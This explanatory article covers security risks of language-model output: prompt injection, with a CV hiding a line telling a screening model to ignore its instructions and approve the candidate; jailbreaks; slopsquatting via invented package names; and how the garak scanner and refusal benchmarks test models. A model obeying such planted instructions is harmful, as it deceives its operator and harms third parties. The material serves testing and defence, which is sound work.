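# Information security risks of language model outputs: malware, encoding attacks and known-bad signatures

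## What a language model's output can do to security

Information security is the protection of computer systems and their data from people who would read, alter or disable them without permission. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can affect it because they produce text, and much of what runs, configures and attacks computers is also text, including program code, commands, database queries, web pages and emails. Most of what a model writes is harmless, but some of it can do damage, either because somebody uses it in an attack or because a program acts on it without checking it.

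### From text to action

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times for a one-page answer. This process does not execute the text it produces. A model generates a program for deleting files in the same way it generates a recipe, and no files are deleted when it does so.

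Any damage happens after the model produces the text, often when a person copies a script out of a chat window and runs it, or pastes a paragraph into an email and sends it. A person can at least read the text first, though many people won't read two hundred lines of code.

Programs also act on what models write, without reading it as a person would. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* includes the cases of an application that feeds a model's text straight into a shell, the part of an operating system that carries out typed commands, and one that runs whatever database query the model writes. If an application puts the model's text on a web page without first converting it so that browsers treat it as plain text, a visitor's browser will run any script in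 it, with that visitor's access to the site. Security specialists call this cross-site scripting.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a file system or an email account, and set to work through a task in several steps. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, the model itself "never runs anything on its own". The application sends it the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured block of text that names a tool and supplies its arguments: the calendar tool, say, with a date and a title. The application's code reads the block, carries out the operation and puts the result into the next request, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. (For a few tools, web search among them, Anthropic's servers do the running.)

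Before a model's tool call runs, ordinary code can check it and reject it if, for example, the date is invalid or the user doesn't have permission to change the calendar. But whatever the tool fetches, such as a web page or a stranger's email, is added to the text from which the model predicts its next token.

### An older vocabulary

Evaluators of language models have borrowed most of their terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to break a system's security. A classic example is a program that accepts more input than it has set aside memory for. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to make software do what its owner did not allow. Malware is software written to harm a computer system or its users, such as ransomware, which locks the victim's files and demands payment, or a program that records keystrokes. Phishing, which does not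 require a software flaw, is sending people messages that falsely appear to come from someone trustworthy so that they give up a password or open a harmful file.

The word "vulnerability" is hard to apply to language models themselves. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) call the notion of an AI vulnerability "nebulous" in *garak*, the paper that introduced an open-source scanner for testing language models. A program that overruns its memory is faulty by anyone's standard, but whether a model is faulty for writing a keystroke recorder on request depends on what the model is for. It is faulty if it serves schoolchildren as a homework helper, but may be working as intended if it serves a team that tests its own company's defences. Derczynski and colleagues therefore hold that an attack presupposes a policy, because somebody must make an application's purpose known before anyone can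 show that an attacker used it for something else.

### Two kinds of victim

It is most useful to divide the harms by who suffers them. In misuse, the user wants the harmful output and a third party is harmed. In unsafe output handling, the user may intend no harm, but the output damages the system that receives it and harms the people who depend on that system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, makes a related distinction between AI that attackers use and AI that attackers target. The division by victim is slightly different, because a model that an attacker has targeted often causes harm through its subsequent output.

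A language model's output can be misused even when the text itself is harmless. Suppose a user asks a model for a short notice, in the style of a public library, saying that a book is overdue and that the reader can renew it by signing in. The model writes the notice. The user adds a link to an imitation of the library's sign-in page and sends it out, and one recipient enters a password on the false page. The recipient never used the model, and the library sends out much the same words every week. The link and the sender's purpose made the notice phishing, and neither appeared in the conversation with the model.

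The model might have declined if the user had asked openly for a phishing message. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give an answer that its training or filters should prevent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats misuse as a separate attacker's goal, alongside three that also apply to older kinds of AI: making a system unavailable, making it perform wrongly, and extracting private information. Misuse differs from the other three because the attacker uses a system that is still working properly.

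*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a good example of unsafe output handling. A recruiter uses a program that passes each candidate's CV to a model, with an instruction to score it against the job requirements. One candidate has hidden a line of text in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does so. If the program books interviews based on the score, it books one for this candidate without the recruiter knowing that anything is wrong. The recruiter asked for nothing improper, and the favourable score would look harmless to anyone who read it. The fault lies in the program, which acts on the score without checking it.

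The candidate's trick is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model reads so that it follows them instead of its user or operator. It resembles SQL injection, in which attackers type commands in the query language SQL into a web form and a badly written website passes them to its database, which executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate from the command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have the complete cure that SQL injection has, and Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the same cause. Developers can mark off the untrusted text or train the model to give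 the operator's instructions priority. Both make prompt injection harder, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the untrusted text.

Some writers use the term "prompt injection" more broadly. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, an Infosecurity Magazine report on OWASP's list of risks for 2026, defines it as any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including a legitimate user's own input. Under that definition, a jailbreak is a type of prompt injection. The narrower definition separates the two, which makes it easier to distinguish who is harmed. The user writes a jailbreak, whereas a third party writes the hidden line in the CV, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that the user is often the one harmed in such cases.

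The severity of the harm depends on what the output can affect. A model that misjudges a CV wastes an hour of someone's time. If the same model has tools for sending email or changing personnel records, the impact rises, according to David C, to the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

The division by victim is not always clear. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a database assistant in plain language to delete every table, and the application runs the resulting query without checking it. The user is at fault, whether careless or malicious, and the receiving system is the victim. In another case, a model that nobody has attacked recommends a software package that does not exist, and a developer installs malware that someone has published under that name.

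OWASP's top-ten list, revised in August 2026, ranks prompt injection first for the third year in a row. Improper output handling fell from fifth in the 2025 edition to tenth, according to the order SC Media gives. Prompt injection's rank is based more on practitioners' judgement than on recorded damage. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as saying that it would not make the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight it hard, so few clean cases reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the danger were smaller than practitioners believe, and the incident record can't show which explanation is correct. Output handling remains important despite its lower rank, because OWASP's main advice against prompt injection is to limit what a model may do and what its outputs may reach.

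### The safeguards along one request

Several safeguards stand between a request and its consequence. Different people run them, and each person knows a different part of what is happening.

Developers build the earliest safeguard into the model during training. They reward the model for answers that human raters approve of, such as refusing a request for ransomware. Because this safeguard is part of the model, copies of the model include it. It also needs constant upkeep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens this work to a game of cat and mouse, in which developers train against known jailbreaks and attackers look for new ones.

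A filter is a check outside the model. The simplest is a word list, and more elaborate systems use a classifier, which is another model trained to sort harmful text from harmless. One filter can check a request before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before the user receives it. The request filter can miss a harmful request that a careful user has worded innocently, but the answer filter checks the text the model produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filtering as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though it requires extra computation and some attacks still get through. Vassilev and colleagues add that a filter built from a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

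Neither filter gives the recruiter much protection. An output filter has nothing to block, because the answer is only a score. An input filter could search the CV for telltale phrases, but David C warns against relying on this because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

The system that receives the output after filtering has security tools of its own. The library reader's email service may recognise the false link, and an antivirus scanner may recognise a malicious file. For applications, OWASP advises treating the model like any other user, whose input should not be trusted. That means converting its text so that a browser displays it instead of running it, using parameterised queries for anything that goes to a database, and keeping logs. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges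 should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not have. Rules like these apply whatever tokens the model produces, which is a strong reason to rely on them more than on the model to produce safe output.

Account monitoring covers a longer period. The company that hosts the model records each account's requests, and fifty requests together can reveal a purpose that no single one does. The company can then close the account or ask for proof of identity. Some providers also identify accounts that belong to known malicious actors and block them before they send a harmful request. Bans sometimes affect people doing useful safety research. Application operators can also watch for runs of failed tool calls, which may be the first visible sign of an injection because an attacker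 usually has to refine one over several attempts.

All this assumes the model runs on somebody else's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its numerical parameters, and run it in private. There is then no account to monitor and no filter unless the user installs one, and some further training can remove the model's refusals. The receiving system's defences remain, because they don't depend on where the text came from.

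### Three questions about any output

A headline about a model that "wrote malware" leaves most of what matters unclear: whether the output is a working program, a fragment, a general description or a harmless test string; which safeguards, if any, recognise it; and how much it helps an attacker compared with what the same person could do by other means. This last difference is usually called uplift.

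Whether a model's output is malicious, whether a safeguard catches it and whether it helps an attacker are separate questions, and an alarming answer to one often accompanies a reassuring answer to another. Antivirus makers have agreed on a harmless string of characters that their products flag as a virus, so that customers can check that the software is running. A model that prints this string may trigger an alert without helping anyone. Text in an encoding that the model can read but a filter cannot may get past the filter when the same words in plain English would be blocked. A model may also produce real malware without triggering any safeguard, even though the user could have found it just as quickly with a search engine. Tests of refusals and filters help establish what the output is and whether anything catches it, but they reveal very little about uplift, which is how much the model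 adds to what a person could already do. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet.

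## The kinds of output that evaluators check

An evaluator has to decide which outputs to look for and how to recognise each one. A scan can produce thousands of outputs, too many for people to read, so a program usually checks them. Programs are good at finding an exact string but poor at judging what a piece of code is for, so some of the categories below have much better tests than others.

### Output that harms other people

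Malicious code harms the owner of the computer it runs on. Programs have trouble recognising it because ransomware and ordinary backup tools both read and encrypt a user's files, and differ mainly in who holds the key. In many tests, the tester therefore asks openly for malware and counts any answer that contains code as a failure. Having a person or another model read the code is more accurate. Running the code on an isolated computer is more accurate still, but it is slow and leaves the testers with live malware to contain.

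Exploit code harms the operator of the vulnerable software, and it is easier to test because an exploit either works or doesn't. The evaluator gives the model a small program with a known flaw, runs the program on the input the model proposes, and checks whether the program does something it should not be able to do.

Phishing text harms the person who receives it. It can be worded just like a genuine notice, so no pattern of words identifies it reliably. Evaluators ask people or another model to grade how persuasive the message is. The grade reflects writing skill as much as danger, so a good charity appeal would also score well.

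### Output that harms the user or the operator

Insecure code does what the user wanted but contains a vulnerability, such as a login page that allows SQL injection. The user asked for nothing improper and usually doesn't notice the flaw. The harm falls on the user and anyone whose data the program holds. Evaluators look for insecure code with static analysis, which searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. Static analysis misses flaws that arise from how distant parts of a program interact, and it flags some lines that are harmless in context.

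Active content is text that the receiving program treats as instructions, such as a script in a web page. Terminals, the windows in which programmers type commands, also treat certain invisible sequences of characters as instructions to change the text colour, move the cursor or erase a line. If a model's answer contains such a sequence, an administrator who reads the answer in a log may see something different from what the model wrote. A test can find these sequences easily, but whether they have any effect depends on the program that displays them.

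OWASP calls the underlying mistake improper output handling. Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* summarises it as an application's failure to validate or clean a model's output before passing it to another component. The same output can therefore be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

Leaked secrets include passwords, access keys, personal details from the training data and the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model. The best test is to put a made-up secret, such as a password, in the hidden instructions, try to get the model to reveal it and search the answers for it. Without a planted secret, the tester has to search for text that looks like a password or key, and a model can easily generate a realistic key that doesn't work.

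Test signatures, such as the standard string that antivirus products flag, are harmless. Evaluators use them to check whether anything scans a model's output, and a plain text search can detect them.

### Invented packages

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install with a single command from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask models for code, note the package names they invent and publish malware under those names. A programmer who later receives the same suggestion and follows it installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

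*1st April 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes an early demonstration in which Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models, noticed an invented package name that kept recurring, and published a harmless package under that name. The package had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated copying services also download packages, so the number of programmers who had followed a model's advice was probably lower.

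Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often newer models invent packages, using the same questions as an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model had written the rest. In April 2026 Churilov put nearly 40,000 questions, split evenly between Python and JavaScript, to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. A program extracted the package names from the 199,840 answers, and in November Churilov checked them against the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Names registered after the model produced them still counted as invented.

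For each of the five models, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned did not exist. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The commercial models had therefore barely improved, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, had a rate similar to theirs, at 4.8%. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per answer, because it returned no usable code for nearly a third of the questions.

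All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of several companies at once. Churilov puts the cost of a comparable search for invented names at about $1,160. Even so, the attack appears to be rare so far. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names. Part of Churilov's list was accidentally public during that time, and the names on it attracted no more registrations than the unpublished ones. However, the study could only rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, and a rise from 1% to 3.5% would be large in relative terms. At least 23 of the suggested names had previously hosted malware that the registries removed, and somebody registered one more with malware after the experiment.

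Other models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, on average, 24.7% of the Python packages from eight models were invented. Some of the eight are very small, and one with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of its packages. Adding looked-up material to the prompt reduced the average to 11.5%. Mistakenly counting modules that come with Python itself as invented raised the average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

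Which package names should count as errors is also debatable. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether a package exists, then uses its name and registry details to judge whether it looks suspicious. Half of the names it flagged belonged to registered packages that were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov's method counts such a name as real if the package existed when the model suggested it. Checking only for existence therefore misses cases where a programmer wanted the well-known project but gets the wrong code.

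### How garak tests a model

garak, the open-source scanner that Derczynski and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers most of these categories. Its design follows that of Nmap, a program that sends data to the machines on a network and analyses what comes back. The current version, garak 0.18.0, has more than 190 probes and can test anything from a bare model to a finished application with filters and tools.

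To test for malware with garak, the user first chooses a generator, garak's term for the connection to the system under test. A probe then supplies the prompts. garak has four malware probes. One openly requests malware in general terms, and another requests particular kinds, such as ransomware or a program that records keystrokes. A third requests components that don't sound malicious but that malware often needs, and the last requests code that hides from security software.

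An optional part called a buff can change the prompts before garak sends them, for instance by paraphrasing or translating them. The generator then sends each prompt several times, five by default, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. garak records each prompt and its answers together as an attempt. A controlling part called the harness normally runs the detectors recommended for each probe. Each detector gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, and garak counts scores above a set threshold as hits, meaning failures by the system under test.

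The malware detector uses text patterns to decide whether an answer contains code in any programming language, but it does not examine what the code does. The documentation for garak's detector describes it as tuned for recall (the share of real failures it catches) rather than precision (the share of its hits that are real failures). The detector would record a hit if a model refused to write ransomware but offered a short script to check whether the user's backups are intact, and a pass if the model explained in prose how to build the ransomware.

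The encoding probes send encoded text, and their detector searches the answer for the decoded version. A match shows that the model decoded and repeated the text, which is not necessarily harmful. The signature probes ask the model for standard test strings, which garak finds by simple text matching. They are off by default because they are useful only when the target should be scanning its output for viruses, spam or phishing. A model without such a scanner has not failed if it prints the antivirus string. The signature probes' low importance rating reflects this. On the scale in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, which runs from tier 1 (most important) to tier 9 (least important), the signature probes are in tier 9, the malware probes in tier 2 and the probe for invented Ruby packages in tier 1.

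To detect invented packages, garak compares the package names in an answer with stored copies of the registries. The Python, JavaScript and Ruby copies date from October 2024, so garak may flag a newer model for correctly recommending a package from 2025. Earlier versions of Churilov's study also relied on old lists, and they counted some correct import statements as inventions because a package's name can differ from the name programmers use in code. Fixing both errors lowered every model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

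At the end of a run, garak writes a full record, a separate log of the hits and a summary that a person can read in a browser. The plainest result is the share of answers that were hits, but this can hide a lot. garak's *Reporting* therefore describes a further measure, hit@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a prompt is a hit. If a model gives *n* answers to a prompt and *c* of them are hits, then

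hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. garak averages the result over all prompts. Suppose that five prompts receive five answers each and that five of the 25 answers are hits, a rate of 20%. If each prompt produced one hit, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%, so an attacker who keeps trying will succeed with any of the prompts. If one prompt produced all five hits, hit@5 is only 20%, and the developer has a single prompt to worry about.

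garak also calculates a margin of error when it has at least 30 results. If somebody has measured how often the detector is wrong, the margin takes this into account. Otherwise garak assumes that the detector is perfect, which makes the result look more certain than it is. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated some of the detectors against labelled examples.

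### How the lists differ

Meta's CyberSecEval is another widely used set of tests. The first version, released in December 2023, contained requests for help with cyberattacks and a test for insecure code. To build the insecure-code test, Meta's researchers ran a static analyser over open-source software to find insecure passages. They gave each model the lines before such a passage, or a description of what it did, and asked the model to write the code. The analyser then checked the result. The models of that time wrote vulnerable code in about 30% of cases. When the researchers checked by hand, 96% of the analyser's warnings were correct and it had caught 79% of the insecure code. The 30% figure is now too old to be much of a guide to current models, but any detector needs checks like these before anyone relies on its scores. Later versions added exploit writing, prompt injection, phishing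 conversations with a simulated victim and, in 2025, defensive work such as repairing flaws.

OWASP's list ranks the risks to applications that contain a language model, and it comes with advice instead of a test. In the 2026 edition, according to SC Media, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency directly follow prompt injection. Some entries don't describe outputs. In unbounded consumption, for example, the attacker makes the operator pay for expensive computation. The security company Invicti notes that this entry rose from tenth to sixth place.

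| Output | garak | Closest entry in OWASP's 2026 list | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Malware probes | None | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Exploit code | A few requests within the malware probes | None | Small programs with a flaw to exploit |
| Phishing text | Test signature only | None | Conversations with a simulated victim |
| Insecure code | No dedicated group of probes | Misinformation | Static analysis of the model's code |
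| Invented packages | Probes for several programming languages | Misinformation, supply chain | None |
| Active content | Web and terminal probes | Improper output handling | None; misuse of a code interpreter is the nearest |
| Leaked secrets | Training-data and hidden-instruction probes | Sensitive information disclosure, hidden context exposure | Prompt injection tests with a planted secret |
| Test signatures | Signature probes, off by default | Improper output handling | None |

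The OWASP column has gaps because OWASP's list covers risks to applications. An application is not damaged when a user asks it for ransomware and gets it, so the list has no obvious place for that event, and garak's malware probes have no OWASP label. A company that groups its scan results by OWASP category could therefore miss the results of these probes. The numbering can also mislead. garak's signature probes are labelled LLM02, which meant insecure output handling in OWASP's original 2023 list but now means sensitive information disclosure.

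### Does a failure need a policy?

Derczynski and colleagues argue that an attack presupposes a policy, so when interpreting scan results, they write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". They say that getting harmful text out of such a model may be bad form but is not a security issue. They also conclude that garak's results are not a benchmark (a standard test for ranking models). Users choose different probes to suit their applications, new attacks keep appearing, and developers can train a model to resist known attacks without making it safer against others.

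The claim about policy is convincing for output whose acceptability varies, such as a keystroke recorder, which suits a security team but not a homework helper. It is less convincing for output that no operator wants. For example, an evaluator can presume a policy against a coding assistant recommending attackers' packages, even if the operator hasn't written one. Misuse raises a different problem, because the victim has no say in the policy. Ransomware does a hospital the same harm whether or not the model's operator had a rule against writing it. Derczynski and colleagues could reply that this is a harm but not a security failure of the model. That is consistent, but then a clean scan under a permissive policy gives no assurance to anyone outside the application.

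Even if every failure depends on a policy, scores can be compared when two models take the same test under the same policy. A company choosing a model for its customer-service desk needs this comparison, and so does a developer checking whether a new version is worse than the last. Both have to keep the probes, detectors, number of answers and version of garak the same. New attacks are a stronger objection, but they mainly limit what a good score can show, since a model that resists every published attack may still fail against a new one. A low score correctly shows that a model is vulnerable when it fails against an old, well-known attack that anybody can use.

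The garak project has moved towards comparing models. Its 2024 paper already reported how often seven models produced toxic text in response to the same automated attacker, from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. garak's *Calibration* now describes a score relative to a set of reference models. garak takes the target's pass rate, subtracts the reference models' average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. If the reference models pass 60% of the time on average with a standard deviation of 10 points, a target that passes 75% of the time scores +1.5, which is much better than average, but it still fails a quarter of the time. The documentation warns about this and explains that the project prefers open-weight reference models because they are easier to test. A good relative score therefore shows that a model does better than a mostly open-weight group,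 which may not be the group a buyer has in mind.

Another recent addition, garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, lets an operator set a policy by marking each behaviour as allowed, forbidden or undecided. CAS was experimental and incomplete as of July 2026. garak separately records how the model responds to requests that use no attack technique, and can list where those responses differ from the policy. It also separates an attack's technique from the behaviour the attacker wants, so a user can try one technique against many behaviours.

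This is a sensible way to act on the 2024 argument, but it gives "policy" a second meaning. Derczynski and colleagues used the word for the application builder's intentions. The new documentation also uses it for the model's observed behaviour, so a model that writes ransomware whenever anyone asks has a policy of writing ransomware. Evaluators can then measure how much a jailbreak adds, which is nothing if the model complies anyway. That measure alone is not enough to judge safety, because attacks would add the least to the most compliant model. The comparison with the operator's own list prevents this mistake, if the operator has written one.

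### Hard cases

A port scanner is a program that tries the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections and lists those that respond. Administrators use port scanners to find services they forgot to switch off, and intruders use them to look for a way in. Nmap, which garak's design is based on, is a port scanner. A simple port scanner isn't malware, since it neither damages the machines it examines nor gets into them. But if a model wrote one in response to a malware probe, garak's malware detector would flag the answer because it contains code. The argument about policy holds up well here, because a network administrator's assistant that refused to write a port scanner would be failing at its job, while a bank might reasonably forbid its customer chatbot to write one.

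A beginner might ask how to make a button on a web page display a greeting. A correct answer includes a script tag, which marks code for the browser to run, so a detector that searches for script tags will flag it. If the tutorial website converts the answer to plain text before displaying it, the reader sees the code and nothing runs. Otherwise, the reader's browser runs the script, which is harmless here but might not be in another answer. The fault is in the website whether or not the script is harmful, so testing the model alone cannot reveal it. An evaluator has to put the answer through the real page and check whether the browser runs it. Deleting every script tag from the model's answers would protect a website that doesn't convert them to plain text, but it would also remove code that the tutorial needs.

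In the last case, a lecturer asks for a short program with a memory error for students to find. A static analyser correctly flags the code as insecure. A model that silently corrected the error would pass the analyser's check but fail to do what the lecturer asked. CyberSecEval's test for insecure code avoids this problem because its prompts never ask for a flaw, but an evaluator who works with real conversations has to read each request along with the code. It also helps to check whether the answer says where the error is, since students may copy the program into other projects.

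## Requests for malicious code and how refusal is measured

A refusal test sends a model requests for working malicious software and records how many it declines. CyberSecEval's test for insecure code instead checks whether a model's answers to innocent requests contain security flaws. A model can refuse every request for ransomware and still write login pages that allow SQL injection. It can also write secure code but supply ransomware to anyone who asks. People often call both tests "code security", and Young and Moody (2026) found in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* that writers on the subject routinely confuse them.

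One review compares thirteen public collections of test prompts released between July 2023 and October 2025. It concludes that refusal rates from different collections can't be compared, even for the same model, because the collections contain different kinds of requests and use different scoring methods.

### Explanations and programs

Asking how a program that records keystrokes works is different from asking for the program. Textbooks contain the explanation, and a reader who wants to misuse it still has to do the programming. Many prompt collections mix the two kinds of request. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five language models sort 3,133 prompts from four collections according to whether they were requests for runnable code or for text. Only 130 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely reused collection from 2023, were requests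 for code. Young and Moody had selected 1,820 prompts from CySecBench, a much larger collection, for wording typical of programming requests, but 1,125 of these were requests for text.

The mixture of requests for text and requests for code matters if models treat the two differently, and Young and Moody report in their review that models do. Thirteen models specialised for programming refused nearly all the requests for text but fewer of the requests for code, with gaps ranging from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The figures come from Young and Moody's own benchmark, which was unpublished when they wrote the review.

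Models oddly refuse the less dangerous kind of request more often, and the choice of prompts may explain part of this. The 388 text requests in Young and Moody's benchmark all come from AdvBench, which covers fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware. One of the examples they gave the sorting models was a request for a terrorist attack plan. A model may refuse that because of its subject, whatever form the answer would take. AdvBench is also old and well known, so developers have had plenty of time to train against it. The gap therefore reflects differences in subject, such as terrorism versus malware, as well as the difference between explaining and programming. To separate the two, a tester would have to ask for both an explanation and code for the same malware.

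A large gap between a model's refusal rates for code and text requests makes its overall rate on a mixed collection hard to interpret. A quarter of AdvBench's prompts ask for code, while all of MalwareBench's do. If a model refused code requests 71.8 percentage points less often than text requests, its overall refusal rate would be about 54 points lower with MalwareBench's mix than with AdvBench's.

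### How the collections differ

Most of the thirteen collections consist of single messages that describe a program and ask the model to write it. RMCBench also gives the model existing code to complete or translate. MOCHA spreads a request over several messages, which lowered the refusal rate of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, by 54.1 percentage points. RedCode and JAWS-Bench test agents. CIRCLE tests models that run their own code on the provider's computers, using requests that would exhaust the processor, memory or disk. No collection tests agents in long conversations, although many programmers now work that way.

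The requests also differ in how openly they state their purpose. Those in AdvBench and RMCBench are openly malicious. ASTRA, a collection of 1,995 prompts, presents its requests as part of a security test or a compliance audit, as a real security tester might. Scam2Prompt's 1,559 prompts are ordinary programming requests that mention no harmful purpose, yet they led models to write code containing the addresses of scam websites in 12.7% to 43.8% of cases across the models tested. It is doubtful whether this is a refusal test, because the developer who makes such a request is a victim, as with invented packages, and the right response is to write the program without the scam address.

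The number of prompts in a benchmark is a poor measure of their variety. CySecBench is the largest collection, with 12,662 prompts, but language models generated them from 657 terms. MalwareBench's 3,520 prompts are 320 requests, each rewritten in 11 ways. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests across all subjects, of which only about ten concern malware or hacking.

Young and Moody merged the collections' malware categories into a list of 22. Ransomware, spyware, phishing, network attacks, data theft and trojans (malware disguised as something useful) each appear in at least seven collections. Only about 50 prompts concern firmware, the software built into a device, and all of them come from ASTRA. Supply-chain attacks (which plant malicious code in components that other programs use), attacks on internet-connected devices, and attacks on hardware, such as those that extract secrets from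 a chip's behaviour, appear in only two collections each. These counts are rough because some collections don't publish a breakdown, so Young and Moody divided those collections' prompts evenly among the categories.

Some of the gaps would be hard to fill with more one-sentence requests. An attack on a device's firmware normally requires a copy of that firmware and tools for testing it, so a test that gave an agent both would be more realistic. Until such a test exists, a high refusal rate is very weak evidence of how a model would respond to a request for firmware malware.

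A collection of prompts can also change the behavior it measures if developers use it to train models to refuse. MOCHA provides 10,084 further prompts for training, and models trained on them refused up to 32.4% more requests from other collections without losing programming ability. This is a good use for such prompts, but a developer who trains on a public collection can no longer use it as a fair test, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has done so.

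### RMCBench and the effect of the mix

RMCBench, released in 2024, was the first collection designed to measure how well models resist requests for malicious code. It tested 11 models, including ChatGPT-4, on 473 prompts. According to Young and Moody, the models refused 28.71% of the prompts on average. They refused 40.36% of text-to-code prompts, which describe a program in words, but only 11.52% of code-to-code prompts, which supply code for the model to work on.

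These three figures are enough to recover the mix. If *t* is the share of text-to-code prompts, then

40.36*t* + 11.52(1 − *t*) = 28.71

and *t* = (28.71 − 11.52) / (40.36 − 11.52) ≈ 0.60. About 60% of the prompts were therefore text-to-code. Had the share been 90%, the same models giving the same answers would have scored

0.9 × 40.36 + 0.1 × 11.52 ≈ 37.5%

which is nearly nine points higher. With only 10% text-to-code prompts they would have scored 14.4%. A newspaper could have reported any of these figures as the rate at which language models refuse to write malware.

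The models are now obsolete, so the 28.71% figure is only of historical interest, but the same arithmetic applies to any average over mixed prompts. Publishing the rate for each kind of prompt along with the average solves the problem.

The effect of including code in a request may depend on the task. In RMCBench, models asked to write malicious code were more compliant when the request contained code, but in RedCode, agents asked to carry out risky operations refused less often when the instructions were in ordinary language than when they were in code.

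### Agreement about labels

Somebody, or some program, has to decide whether each answer is a refusal. If two careful judges would often disagree, a refusal rate depends on which of them the tester happened to use. Researchers commonly measure agreement among several judges with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of judges. P_e is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often the judges use each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

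None of the thirteen collections came with a kappa for its refusal labels. The authors alone labelled some collections, and a program or a language model labelled others. Young and Moody's entry on MalwareBench describes a comparison with three human experts, so their claim that no collection has a human baseline for checking such automatic labels is too strong.

Young and Moody used five models to label each of the 3,133 prompts in their prompt bank as "code" or "knowledge", and at least three models had to choose the same label. All five agreed on 69.3% of the prompts, and kappa was 0.876, which is high by the usual standards. After a final quality check, they published 1,554 of the code requests, along with the 388 text requests from AdvBench.

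Young and Moody (2026) have since enlarged the bank in *Code as a Weapon*. A new panel of judges sorted 6,675 prompts from eight collections and labeled 4,748 of them as requests for code. The new and old panels agreed on 94.45% of the prompts that both had sorted. Young and Moody say that the panels had no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next appears in both lists, so only four of the five judges were new. The agreement still suggests that the sorting is reliable.

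However, the sorting doesn't supply the missing statistic. The judges saw only the prompts, not the models' answers, and decided only whether each prompt asked for code, not whether the request was malicious. A tester who uses the bank can avoid mixing code requests with text requests but still has to show that the refusal labels are reliable. Nobody has checked the sorting against human judgement either.

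Kappa can be misleading when nearly every item has the same label. All 473 RMCBench prompts ask for code, and kappa for that collection was −0.001 even though the judges hardly ever disagreed. Suppose two judges each answer "code" 99% of the time. They would agree on about 98% of the prompts by chance (0.99² + 0.01²), so if they actually agree on 98%, kappa is about zero. Refusal labels will have the same problem as models improve, because when a model refuses almost everything, nearly all its responses get the same label. Young and Moody now also publish the plain rate of agreement when one label dominates, and reports of refusal tests should include it too.

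### Four ways to score an answer

The method that takes the least compute searches each answer for a list of refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that". It is fast, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But it can miss refusals that use other words, and it can miscount an answer as a refusal because models sometimes apologise before doing what the user asked. garak's malware detector avoids the second problem by looking for code instead.

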